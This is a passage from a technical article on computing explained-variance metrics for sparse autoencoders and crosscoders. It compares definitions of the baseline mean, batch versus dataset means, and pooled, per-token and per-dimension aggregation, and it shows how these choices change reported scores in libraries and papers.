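So far the mean has entered only through the denominator. Some code also subtracts a mean in the numerator, from the errors. Let $\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ be the error on token $i$, and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ the mean error. The score is then

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}.$$

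*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use this formula. So does the Weights & Biases experiment report *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, under the name "fraction of variance explained".

The identity that linked the two denominators works for the errors as well. The sum of squared errors equals the sum of squared deviations from the mean error plus $N \lVert \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2$, and therefore

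$$\text{explained variance} = \text{FVE} + \frac{N \lVert \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}.$$

The autoencoder in the four-token example always outputs a first coordinate that is 1 too low, so its mean error is (1, 0). This offset accounts for 4 of the 6 units of squared error. Taking the variance of the errors removes the offset, so the unexplained fraction is 2/42 instead of 6/42 and the score is 0.952 instead of 0.857.

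The Python library scikit-learn has a separate function for each version. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* counts the offset and scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* ignores it. In the library's own example, the true values are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the predictions are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The predictions are too high by 0.25 on average, and the two functions return 0.948 and 0.957. When the errors average zero, the results are identical. The documentation recommends R squared in most cases. (To get 0.857 and 0.952 on the four tokens, both functions need the setting `multioutput='variance_weighted'`, because by default they average the coordinates' scores without weights.)

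The gap can be much larger than in these examples. The table shows what happens when someone shifts the autoencoder's outputs by a constant.

| Output for the four tokens | FVE | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's outputs | 0.857 | 0.952 |
| The same outputs plus (1, 0) | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| The same outputs minus (10, 0) | −10.57 | 0.952 |
| (0, 0) every time | −9.52 | 0 |

The third row shows a realistic bug, in which someone subtracts the mean before running the autoencoder and forgets to add it back to the output. The FVE drops sharply, which reveals the mistake, but the explained variance does not change.

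### When ignoring an offset hides a fault

A fully trained SAE should have little offset on its training data. If the decoder has its own bias, changing that bias shifts every output equally without affecting the latents or the sparsity penalty. Training on squared error can therefore adjust the bias until the mean error is zero, at which point the two scores agree. Many SAEs also subtract the same bias from the input before encoding, so changing it also changes the latents, and the agreement is only approximate. A clear gap between the scores is a sign of unfinished training, evaluation on different data or a mistake in the code.

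When the mean vector is long, training may end before the bias has fully learned it. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, the bias learned about 99% of the mean within about 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or below. When $\gamma$ was about 20, it had learned only about 90% after 2 million steps, and when $\gamma$ was 30 or more, only 50–70%.

If an SAE at $\gamma = 20$ has a bias equal to 90% of the mean and all its latents are off, the missing tenth of the mean is twice as long as $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ and adds four times the total variance to the error. This SAE has an explained variance of 0, an FVE of −4 and an uncentered score of 0.988.

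A working SAE would do better than that, because its latents learn the mean faster than the bias does and make up for much of what the bias is missing. This removes most of the offset from the errors, but some latents are then used to reproduce a constant. Neither the FVE nor the explained variance measures this directly. Simon and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the bias to the center of the activations before training.

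The more forgiving score, explained variance, still has a reasonable use. If the decoder has its own bias, adding the mean error to it removes the offset without changing any latent. Explained variance is the FVE that the SAE would have after this repair, at least on the same data. A researcher who only wants to know which latents fire on which text can ignore the offset, but it matters when the outputs go back into the model, because it shifts the activation at every token by the same amount.

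Explained variance ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction error, but reporting the mean squared error as well makes up for most of this. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* and the Weights & Biases report both give the two figures. The mean squared error includes the offset, so a reader who also has the total variance can work out the FVE. Comparing the FVE with the explained variance can then show how much of the error comes from the offset. For the fine-tuned CLIP model, some of the rise in FVU may have come from a shift in the mean representation, which a new bias would fix, and some from changes that the old dictionary can't express. Computing the explained variance on the same representations would separate the two.

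## Choosing whose mean to subtract: the batch or the whole data set

The reference definition uses the mean of all the tokens it scores, but evaluation code rarely holds all of their activations in memory at once. A million vectors with 4,096 entries each take up about 16 gigabytes in single precision. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the documentation of a library from the research group EleutherAI, says that the library computes activations on the fly and caches none on disk, so it can handle very large models and data sets. Such code processes one batch, discards it and moves on to the next.

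When the first batch arrives, nobody knows the dataset mean yet, but the batch's own mean takes one line of code. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses SAEs to improve CLIP's image classification, defines its FVU with the batch mean. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, take each variance over the tokens of one evaluation batch. (Running sums over the batches would give the dataset mean without storing anything, as a later section shows.)

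The mean of a batch is the constant that fits that batch best, so subtracting it instead of the dataset mean makes the denominator smaller or leaves it the same. This tends to lower the score.

### Variation within batches and between them

Suppose the $N$ tokens are in batches of $B$ tokens each, and let $\mathbf{m}_b$ be the mean of batch $b$. The total sum of squares then splits into two parts:

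$$\sum_{i} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 = \sum_b \sum_{i \in b} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{m}_b \rVert^2 + B \sum_b \lVert \mathbf{m}_b - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2.$$

The total variation in the data set is the variation within batches plus the variation between them. Subtracting batch means removes the variation between batches from the denominator, but the autoencoder's errors in reproducing that variation stay in the numerator.

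The size of the loss depends on how similar the tokens of a batch are. Let $V$ be the total variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between tokens of one batch: the average dot product of two different tokens' deviations from $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, divided by $V$. It is 0 for unrelated tokens and 1 if all the tokens of a batch are identical. The squared distance of a batch mean from the dataset mean averages

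$$\frac{1}{B^2}\Big[B\,V + B(B-1)\,\rho V\Big] = V\left[\frac{1}{B} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)\rho\right].$$

The first term in the brackets pairs each token with itself, and the second pairs it with the other tokens of its batch. Subtracting the result from $V$ leaves the expected variance within a batch:

$$V_{\text{within}} = V\Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)(1 - \rho).$$

If the code sums the errors and the within-batch variation over all batches before dividing, the FVU it computes is the reference FVU divided by $(1 - 1/B)(1 - \rho)$. The table applies this formula to an autoencoder with a reference FVE of 0.857, using illustrative values of $\rho$.

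| Tokens per batch | $\rho$ | FVE with batch means |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.837 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.853 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.857 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.841 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.796 |
| 4,096 | 0.3 | 0.796 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.714 |

The effect is negligible in batches of thousands of unrelated tokens, and at 4,096 tokens it lowers the score by less than 0.0001. When tokens are correlated, however, larger batches do not remove the effect, as the two rows with $\rho = 0.3$ show.

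### How much the tokens of a batch have in common

*Llama Scope* (2024), the report on a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, states that activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated. The documentation of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, says the same of consecutive activations. Both projects shuffle activations in a buffer before training. SAELens fills its buffer, shuffles it, uses half of the contents as batches, then refills it and repeats.

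In one of SAELens's examples, the buffer holds 32,768 activations from 128 texts and each batch has 4,096, so at most about one pair of tokens in 128 within a batch comes from the same text. Even if such pairs had a correlation of 0.3 and tokens from different texts had none, $\rho$ for the batch would be only about 0.002. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a buffer of the same size. With buffers this large, a batch mean is nearly as good as the dataset mean.

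An evaluation loop that reads documents in order doesn't have this protection. If each batch is one document, $\rho$ is the full correlation within a document. If each batch contains several documents of equal length, $\rho$ is roughly that correlation divided by the number of documents. Image data sets have a similar problem when the images are stored class by class.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, avoided correlated tokens by taking one position from each sequence of 2,048 tokens. Li's SAEs for one layer of Pythia-70M had an FVU of about 0.109 on 512 such positions and about 0.113 on a separate sample of 1,048,576 activations. Subtracting the mean of only 512 unrelated tokens should raise the FVU by about 0.2%, but the smaller sample's FVU was about 3% lower. The gap must come mostly from which tokens were sampled, which matters more at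 this sample size than the choice of mean.

### The four tokens in batches of two

There are three ways to divide the four-token example into two batches of two. The activations, outputs and reference FVE (0.857) are the same in every row below.

| Batches | Variation within | Variation between | FVE, summed before dividing | FVE, average of the two batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 and 4, then 2 and 3 | 37 | 5 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
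| Tokens 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | 5 | 37 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Tokens 1 and 2, then 3 and 4 | 42 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.769 |

Tokens 1 and 4 lie on opposite sides of the dataset mean, as do tokens 2 and 3, so the batch means stay close to (10, 0) and most of the variation remains in the denominator. Each batch has a squared error of 3 and a variation of 18.5, which gives an FVE of 0.838.

Tokens 1 and 3 lie on the same side, at (12, 1) and (14, 0). Their mean is (13, 0.5), and each token's squared distance from it is 1.25, so the batch's total variation is 2.5. The squared error of 3 is larger than this, so the FVE is negative, at −0.20. Tokens 2 and 4 lie on the other side and give the same FVE. Here $\rho$ is 0.76, as it might be for a batch taken from one very uniform document.

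Baker and Li would get 0.80 for this second pairing instead of −0.20, because their formula uses the variance of the errors. It therefore subtracts a batch mean in the numerator as well, which shrinks the numerator by a factor of $(1 - 1/B)(1 - \rho_e)$, where $\rho_e$ is the correlation between the errors in a batch. The factor $1 - 1/B$ cancels, so the result differs from the one with dataset means only if the activations and their reconstruction errors are correlated to different degrees. They are in this example, since the same formula gives 0.952 with dataset means. Baker and Li evaluated their sampled models in batches of 1,024, and at that size the difference would be very small if the tokens were shuffled.

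### Averaging the batches' scores

Averaging the batch scores has a separate effect, shown in the last row of the table. Both batches have a mean of (10, 0), so subtracting batch means instead of the data-set mean changes nothing, and the summed score is still 0.857. But the first batch has an FVE of 0.6 and the second 0.9375, which average to 0.769. Averaging gives the batches equal weight, even though the second contains 32 of the 42 units of variation.

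Let $r_b$ be the FVU of batch $b$ and $w_b$ the variation within it. Summing before dividing gives an average of the $r_b$ weighted by $w_b$, and the plain average differs from it by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_b r_b - \frac{\sum_b w_b r_b}{\sum_b w_b} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(r_b, w_b)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $K$ is the number of batches and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the $w_b$. Averaging lowers the FVE when the batches with little variation have the worst ratios. This is common, because the same squared error makes a worse ratio when the denominator is small. If the autoencoder does worst on the most varied batches, averaging raises the score instead.

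When batches are very small, averaging the batch scores can distort the FVE more than subtracting batch means does. Across all six possible pairs of the four tokens, subtracting batch means and summing before dividing gives an FVE of 0.786, compared with the reference value of 0.857. Averaging the six scores instead gives 0.469.

Extending correct code can easily introduce this mistake. The sample evaluator in SAELens's documentation draws ten batches, computes the mean squared error and L0 on each, and averages the results. If the batches are of equal size, this is exact for both measures because each is an average over tokens. Adding the FVE to the same loop, however, produces an average of ratios.

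Shuffling thousands of tokens usually makes the batches similar enough that the choice of mean doesn't matter, except when there are rare outliers. If one token in 1,024 is an outlier, about 78% of shuffled batches of 256 tokens contain none, compared with about 2% of batches of 4,096. The GPT-2 SAEs of Delisle and Tan had an FVE of 0.996 with outliers and 0.906 without them. If outliers occurred at this rate and added almost nothing to the error, the average of the batch scores would be about 0.93 for batches of 256 and 0.99 for batches of 4,096.

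### The batch mean in a training loss

*FineScope*, which trains SAEs to select data for specialized language models, uses the FVU as the reconstruction term of its loss:

$$L_{\text{FVU}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i - \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{m}_b \rVert^2}.$$

The batch mean is convenient for training because it requires no preliminary pass over the data, and the denominator adjusts automatically to the scale of each layer. The denominator contains no trainable weights, so within a batch it rescales the gradient of the squared reconstruction error without changing its direction.

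*FineScope* reports an SAE batch size of 8. If the eight vectors are unrelated, the within-batch variance is on average 7/8 of the total, so the loss overestimates the reference FVU by about 14%, before counting the separate effect of averaging over batches. This hardly matters for training, because the factor stays about the same throughout, and tuning the learning rate and the weights of the other loss terms compensates for it. A greater concern is that the denominator varies a lot between such small batches. When the eight vectors are similar, the denominator is small, so their errors have an outsized influence on that training step.

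The paper also argues that dividing by the variance makes the weights of the other loss terms easier to transfer between layers. This holds for its auxiliary term, which trains inactive latents to predict the remaining error and has the same denominator. The argument is less convincing for the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latent strengths. If the activations become ten times as large, the FVU stays the same, but the strengths and the penalty also become ten times as large unless the decoder's directions change length.

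Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for a constant factor in a training loss, but not in a reported score. Two people could run the same SAE on the same text and get different scores because one used smaller batches or didn't shuffle. Li uses the mean of each training batch of 4,096 activations in the auxiliary loss, but computes the reported FVUs on separate fixed samples of 512, 65,536 or 1,048,576 activations.

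The one good reason to use batch means in an evaluation is to measure how well the SAE reproduces differences within documents. Each batch must contain exactly one document, so that subtracting the batch mean removes whatever is constant within that document, perhaps including its language or topic, from the denominator. Each document's mean error must be removed from the numerator as well, and the resulting score needs its own name.

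### Means carried over from other data

A third option is to compute the mean on one data set and use it on another. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a single mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for all tokens and sums the squares before dividing. It trains its SAEs on The Pile and evaluates them on OpenWebText. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean on OpenWebText, the formula is the reference definition. If it comes from The Pile, it is a mean carried over from training, like the one Delisle and Tan use.

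A carried-over mean $\mathbf{m}$ that differs from the test data's own mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ makes the denominator larger, as the zero baseline does. The increase is $N \lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{m} \rVert^2$.

In the four-token example, a training mean of (9, 0) raises the denominator from 42 to 46 and the FVE from 0.857 to 0.870. A training mean of (5, 0) raises the FVE to 0.958.

When training and test tokens come from the same source, the difference is tiny. If the tokens are also independent, the extra term adds about $1/N_{\text{train}} + 1/N_{\text{test}}$ of the total variance, or 0.2% for a large training set and 512 test tokens.

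The argument for a carried-over mean is that it could have been used to predict the test activations, whereas the test mean is known only afterwards. It also makes it possible to score a single activation, which has no variation around its own mean. *Beyond Interpretability* uses such scores to decide whether to steer CLIP by adjusting an image's representation with the SAE's latents. If the image's FVU is above a threshold, the method leaves the representation unchanged.

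On unfamiliar data, however, subtracting a mean carried over from other data can hide a failure. *Beyond Interpretability* applies one SAE, trained on three image collections together, to each collection separately. The FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny ImageNet, which both show many kinds of objects, but about 1.93 on CUB-200, which shows only birds. Subtracting the mean of all three collections would have lowered the 1.93, because that mean fits the bird data less well than the birds' own mean does. The higher figure was the better warning here, since steering with this SAE improved classification on the other two collections but reduced accuracy on the birds by 2.95 and 5.84 percentage points in two versions of CLIP. Telling bird species apart depends on how the birds differ from one another, and an SAE can reconstruct those differences badly while still placing all the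 birds in roughly the right region.

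## Choosing what to sum before dividing

Averaging the scores of separate batches changes the result because it divides before it sums. Tokens and coordinates raise the same problem. Let $e_{ik}$ be the error on token $i$ in coordinate $k$, and let $t_{ik} = x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k$ be the activation's deviation from the dataset mean there. With $N$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, researchers compute the FVU in three ways:

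$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k e_{ik}^2}{\sum_i \sum_k t_{ik}^2}$$

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{\sum_k e_{ik}^2}{\sum_k t_{ik}^2}$$

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_k \frac{\sum_i e_{ik}^2}{\sum_i t_{ik}^2}$$

The pooled version is the reference definition. The per-token version divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averages over tokens. The per-dimension version computes the ratio for each coordinate separately, then averages over coordinates. A forum note by Heimersheim calls the pooled version FVU_A and the per-token version FVU_B, and also mentions the per-dimension version.

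All three give an FVE of 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the mean. Between these two cases, their values can differ widely, as the four-token example shows.

| Aggregation | Ratios | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 6/42 | 0.857 |
| Per-token | 2/5, 2/5, 1/16, 1/16 | 0.769 |
| Per-dimension | 4/40, 2/2 | 0.45 |

### The weight of each token

Let $D_i$ be a token's squared distance from the mean and $r_i$ its squared error divided by $D_i$. The pooled FVU is an average of the $r_i$ weighted by $D_i$. The per-token FVU weights them equally, so it gives tokens near the mean more weight than pooling does. In the example, the two tokens nearest the mean carry 10 of the 42 units of variation, so they have 24% of the weight in the pooled average, compared with 50% in the per-token average. They also have the highest $r_i$, so the per-token method gives a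 lower fraction of variance explained.

A token very close to the mean can dominate the average. If it lies 0.1 from the mean and its error has length 1, its ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. Suppose we add two such tokens to the example, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), each with error (1, 0). The mean stays at (10, 0). The pooled FVE falls from 0.857 to 0.810, and the per-token FVE falls from 0.769 to −32.5, even though the new tokens' errors are no larger than the old ones'.

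Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a token would cause this only if it were close to the mean in nearly all of them. Such tokens should be rare, but code that divides token by token still needs to guard against them. The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, which documents the Overcomplete library, lists a relative loss averaged over samples that includes a constant of $10^{-6}$ to avoid division by zero. This constant prevents an infinite ratio but would hardly change a ratio of 100.

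The per-token ratio does limit the effect of a single distant token. When an outlier at (1010, 0) was added to the example and the autoencoder output (10, 0) for it, the pooled FVE was −0.25. The per-token FVE is 0.687, because the outlier counts as only one token in five.

Computing the FVE per token doesn't make it safe to leave outliers in, however. The same outlier pulls the mean far from the ordinary tokens, which makes their ratios tiny. If the autoencoder reconstructs the outlier well but outputs (10, 0) for all four ordinary tokens, the per-token FVE is still 0.9998.

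### A definition or a bug

Heimersheim considered the pooled formula the sensible one and the per-token ratio less principled, and could not think of a natural quantity that the ratio measures. But Heimersheim had the impression that people treat the two as alternative definitions and have to pick one. Another commenter disagreed and would have been very surprised if the per-token ratio weren't a bug, because it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be zero or close to zero.

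The commenter is right that the per-token ratio isn't a fraction of the variance. Under the pooled definition, no constant output can score above 0, because the mean is the best constant. Under the per-token definition, a constant output can. Suppose three one-dimensional activations are 0, 0 and 3, so their mean is 1. An autoencoder that always outputs 1/3 has a pooled FVE of −0.22 but a per-token FVE of 0.33. The per-token score is positive because the output is close to the two activations nearest the mean, even though it explains none of the differences between tokens.

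On the other side, the two scores often rank autoencoders in the same order. Heimersheim found them roughly proportional across the SAEs at a given layer, with a different factor for each of two layers. The formulas explain why. If the size of the error is unrelated to a token's distance from the mean, then

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{token}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} \approx \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{D_i}\Big).$$

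The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every autoencoder tested on them. It is never below 1, so the per-token score is normally the lower of the two. In the four-token example, the right-hand side is 1.38, but the actual ratio is higher, at 1.62, because the autoencoder makes larger errors on the tokens near the mean.

Per-token scores are therefore fairly safe for comparing SAEs at one layer, but not for comparing across layers or models. Some uses of the per-token ratio are deliberate. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* explicitly defines its FVU this way. The ratio is a legitimate measure of the average relative error per token, and calling it that would cause less confusion.

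### The weight of each coordinate

In the four-token example, the first coordinate has an FVE of 0.9 and the second, which the autoencoder loses entirely, has an FVE of 0. Their plain average is 0.45.

The pooled score uses the same two coordinate scores with different weights. Let $E_k = \sum_i e_{ik}^2$ be the squared error in coordinate $k$, let $T_k = \sum_i t_{ik}^2$ be the variation there, and let $\text{FVE}_k = 1 - E_k/T_k$. The total error is the sum of the $E_k$ and the total sum of squares is the sum of the $T_k$. This gives

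$$\text{FVE}_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k E_k}{\sum_k T_k} = \frac{\sum_k (T_k - E_k)}{\sum_k T_k} = \frac{\sum_k T_k\,\text{FVE}_k}{\sum_k T_k}.$$

The pooled score is the average of the coordinate scores, each weighted by that coordinate's variance. In the example it is (40 × 0.9 + 2 × 0)/42, or 0.857. If all coordinates have the same variance, the pooled score equals the per-dimension average.

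Since version 0.19, scikit-learn's R squared function has given the coordinates equal weights by default. With the setting `raw_values`, it returns the score for each coordinate instead, here 0.9 and 0.

### Turning the axes

The per-dimension average depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the axes of the four-token example by 45 degrees changes the variation from 40 and 2 to 25 and 17, and the squared error from 4 and 2 to 3 in each coordinate. The coordinate scores become 0.88 and 0.824.

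| Axes | Pooled | Per-token | Per-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.45 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Rotated by about 6 degrees, to the principal axes | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.31 |

The pooled and per-token scores use only vector lengths, so rotation doesn't change them. The per-dimension average nearly doubles at 45 degrees because each new coordinate mixes the well-reconstructed direction with the lost one. The last row uses the principal axes, the directions of greatest and least variance. The average is lowest there because one axis has very little variance and the autoencoder's error along it is larger than that variance.

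Equal weights make sense when the coordinates are separate quantities that each matter. If a regression model predicts temperature in degrees and rainfall in millimeters, adding their squared errors gives a total that depends on the units. Averaging the two R squared values avoids this.

In neural networks, the per-dimension average is best justified for the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change the computation. A researcher who wants every neuron to count equally can reasonably use this average, although a neuron that hardly varies will then count as much as one that varies a lot.

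The case is much weaker for the residual stream, where most published SAEs are trained. The layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so it could be rotated, and the matrices adjusted to match, without changing the model's predictions. An average that would move from 0.45 to 0.85 under such a rotation is a poor basis for comparing SAEs. Massive activations are a partial exception, because they occur in a few particular coordinates.

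### What a pooled score can hide

In a pooled score, a direction with nearly all the variance gets nearly all the weight. Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs could therefore score 99.96% overall while missing 33.0% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

Delisle and Tan split the FVU along PC1. Any error vector is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The same holds for deviations from the mean. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

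$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Here $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the error along PC1 divided by the variance along it, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the same ratio for all other directions combined. This is again the variance-weighted average, taken over these two groups.

For Qwen, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1. An SAE that reproduces PC1 perfectly and leaves a third of the remaining variance unexplained has a total FVU of about 0.00037, or an FVE of about 0.9996. A much cruder model that kept only each token's exact position along PC1 and output the mean in every other direction would score almost as well, with an FVE of $w_1$, or about 0.999.

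The table gives Delisle and Tan's results on 200,000 test tokens from WikiText-103, for SAEs with up to 64 active latents per token.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Outside ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
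| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The total FVU varies by a factor of 180 across these models, but the FVU outside PC1 varies by a factor of only 3. Qwen has the best total score and the worst score outside PC1. The total mostly reflects how dominant PC1 is in each model.

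The shortcut $1/(1 - w_1)$ fits the last column because error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error in these SAEs. It fails when an SAE reproduces PC1 badly. In the four-token example, PC1 has 96.2% of the variance, so the shortcut gives an FVU of 3.8 outside PC1. The true figure is 1.28 because about two-thirds of the autoencoder's error is along PC1.

The same distortion affects comparisons between layers of one model. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance at layer 0, 93% at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and has an FVU of 0.15 in the other directions would have a total FVU of 0.135 at layer 0 and 0.010 at layer 4.

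The effect also occurs in released SAEs. Two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, each with about 131,000 latents, have nearly the same total FVU, 0.173 at layer 9 and 0.175 at layer 21. Outside PC1, FVU is 0.180 at layer 9 and 0.272 at layer 21, even though the layer-21 SAE uses more latents per token (58 against 49).

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained on two versions of the vision model DINOv2-base. The standard version stores high-norm activations in some of its image patches, and SAEs trained on the patches had a total FVU of 0.013. The other version has registers, extra tokens that hold these activations instead, and its SAEs had a total FVU of 0.428, more than 30 times higher. Outside PC1, the FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.441.

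An SAE can learn structure outside PC1 even if its FVU there is high. Delisle and Tan compared their SAE with principal component analysis (PCA) on Qwen activations from the training set, using 64 coefficients outside PC1. The SAE left 32% of the remaining variance unexplained, while PCA left 59% with a fixed set of 64 components and 47% with the 64 largest coefficients for each token.

The score outside PC1 should not simply replace the total score either. Massive activations draw the model's attention to certain tokens, so an SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 could seriously disrupt the model when its output replaced the real activation. An experiment with whitening, which rescales the principal components toward equal variance before training, shows that either score can mislead. The last two columns give the language model's prediction loss with the SAE's output in place (lower is better).

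| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened | Outside PC1, standard | Outside PC1, whitened | Loss, standard | Loss, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00040 | 0.00096 | 0.323 | 0.196 | 2.505 | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00435 | 0.00492 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 4.114 | 4.136 |

On Qwen, whitening more than doubled the total FVU but improved the score outside PC1, and the model predicted text better. On GPT-2, the score outside PC1 also improved slightly, but the model predicted text worse, as one would expect from the total FVU. Reporting both scores along with $w_1$ takes little extra work and shows readers how much of the total comes from a single direction.

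Removing the first principal component (PC1) is usually enough to prevent a single direction from dominating the variance. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the second principal component accounts for 0.7% of the total variance, which is about 9% of what remains without PC1.

### Crosscoders and other models with several outputs

A crosscoder generalizes an SAE by reconstructing several sets of activations from one set of latents. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Acausal crosscoders reconstruct the layers they take as input, causal crosscoders predict later layers from earlier ones, and model-diffing crosscoders reconstruct activations from two models to compare them.

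Each output has its own error and its own variance, so there is another choice of what to sum first. One option is to join the activation vectors end to end and compute a pooled FVE on the long vectors. If output $l$ has a total sum of squares $T_l$ and a score $\text{FVE}_l$, the result is

$$\text{FVE}_{\text{joined}} = \frac{\sum_l T_l\,\text{FVE}_l}{\sum_l T_l}.$$

If one output's activations vary over ten times the distance of another's, that output gets a hundred times the weight in the joined score. If it has an FVE of 0.9 and the other has 0.3, the joined score is 0.894, which barely reflects the poor fit on the smaller output. The plain average of the two is 0.6.

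*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that layers differ in scale in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma. In the discussion of Heimersheim's note, one commenter therefore advised against joining the vectors and suggested scoring each layer separately, then averaging only if the scores are similar. This is sound advice because an average of 0.6 could also come from two outputs that both score 0.6. For a causal crosscoder, the variance in each denominator must come from the layer being predicted, not from the input.

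*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, defines explained variance as one minus the FVU and gives 0.8046 as an example. That definition is consistent with either calculation. The choice may matter little here, because light fine-tuning should leave the two models' activations with similar variances, which would make the joined score close to the plain average.

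Scoring each output separately does not solve the problem of a dominant direction within each output. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. When both inputs were the same layer-12 activations, the FVU outside PC1 was 0.366. Doubling the PC1 coefficient in one copy, with everything else unchanged, raised it to 0.445. The training loss is a pooled error, so the crosscoder probably used more of its limited number of latents on the larger PC1 and fewer on the rest. Removing PC1 from both inputs before training lowered the two figures to 0.275 and 0.305.

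A crosscoder used to compare two models is harder to score because the difference between their activations matters most, and it can be very small. Suppose fine-tuning changes each activation by a vector that averages zero and has 1% of the activations' variance. A crosscoder that ignored the change and output the midpoint of the two activations for both models would have an FVE of about 0.9975 on each model, but 0 on the difference between their activations. A model-diffing crosscoder therefore needs a score for that difference as well.

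## What common libraries and papers compute

Most researchers compute the FVE with a library function, so their score depends on that function, its default settings and its version. For the four-token example, three functions that return "explained variance" or something close to it give 0.952, 0.769 and 0.5.

### dictionary_learning

Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's *dictionary_learning* is a library for training SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used it to train the more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, distribute a copy with their own code, and the version stored there in June 2025 contains the library's `evaluate` function. For each batch of activations, this function computes

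$$\texttt{frac\_variance\_explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \text{Var}(x_k - \hat{x}_k)}{\sum_k \text{Var}(x_k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the coordinates and each variance is over the tokens in the batch. If the user asks for several batches, the function averages their scores. The baseline is therefore the batch mean, and the score ignores any error that is the same on every token.

The default is to use a single batch. In the Weights & Biases report, which uses the same formula, the logged score moved by about 0.02 between logging steps. The final scores for standard and variational TopK SAEs were 0.71 and 0.72, a smaller difference than this fluctuation.

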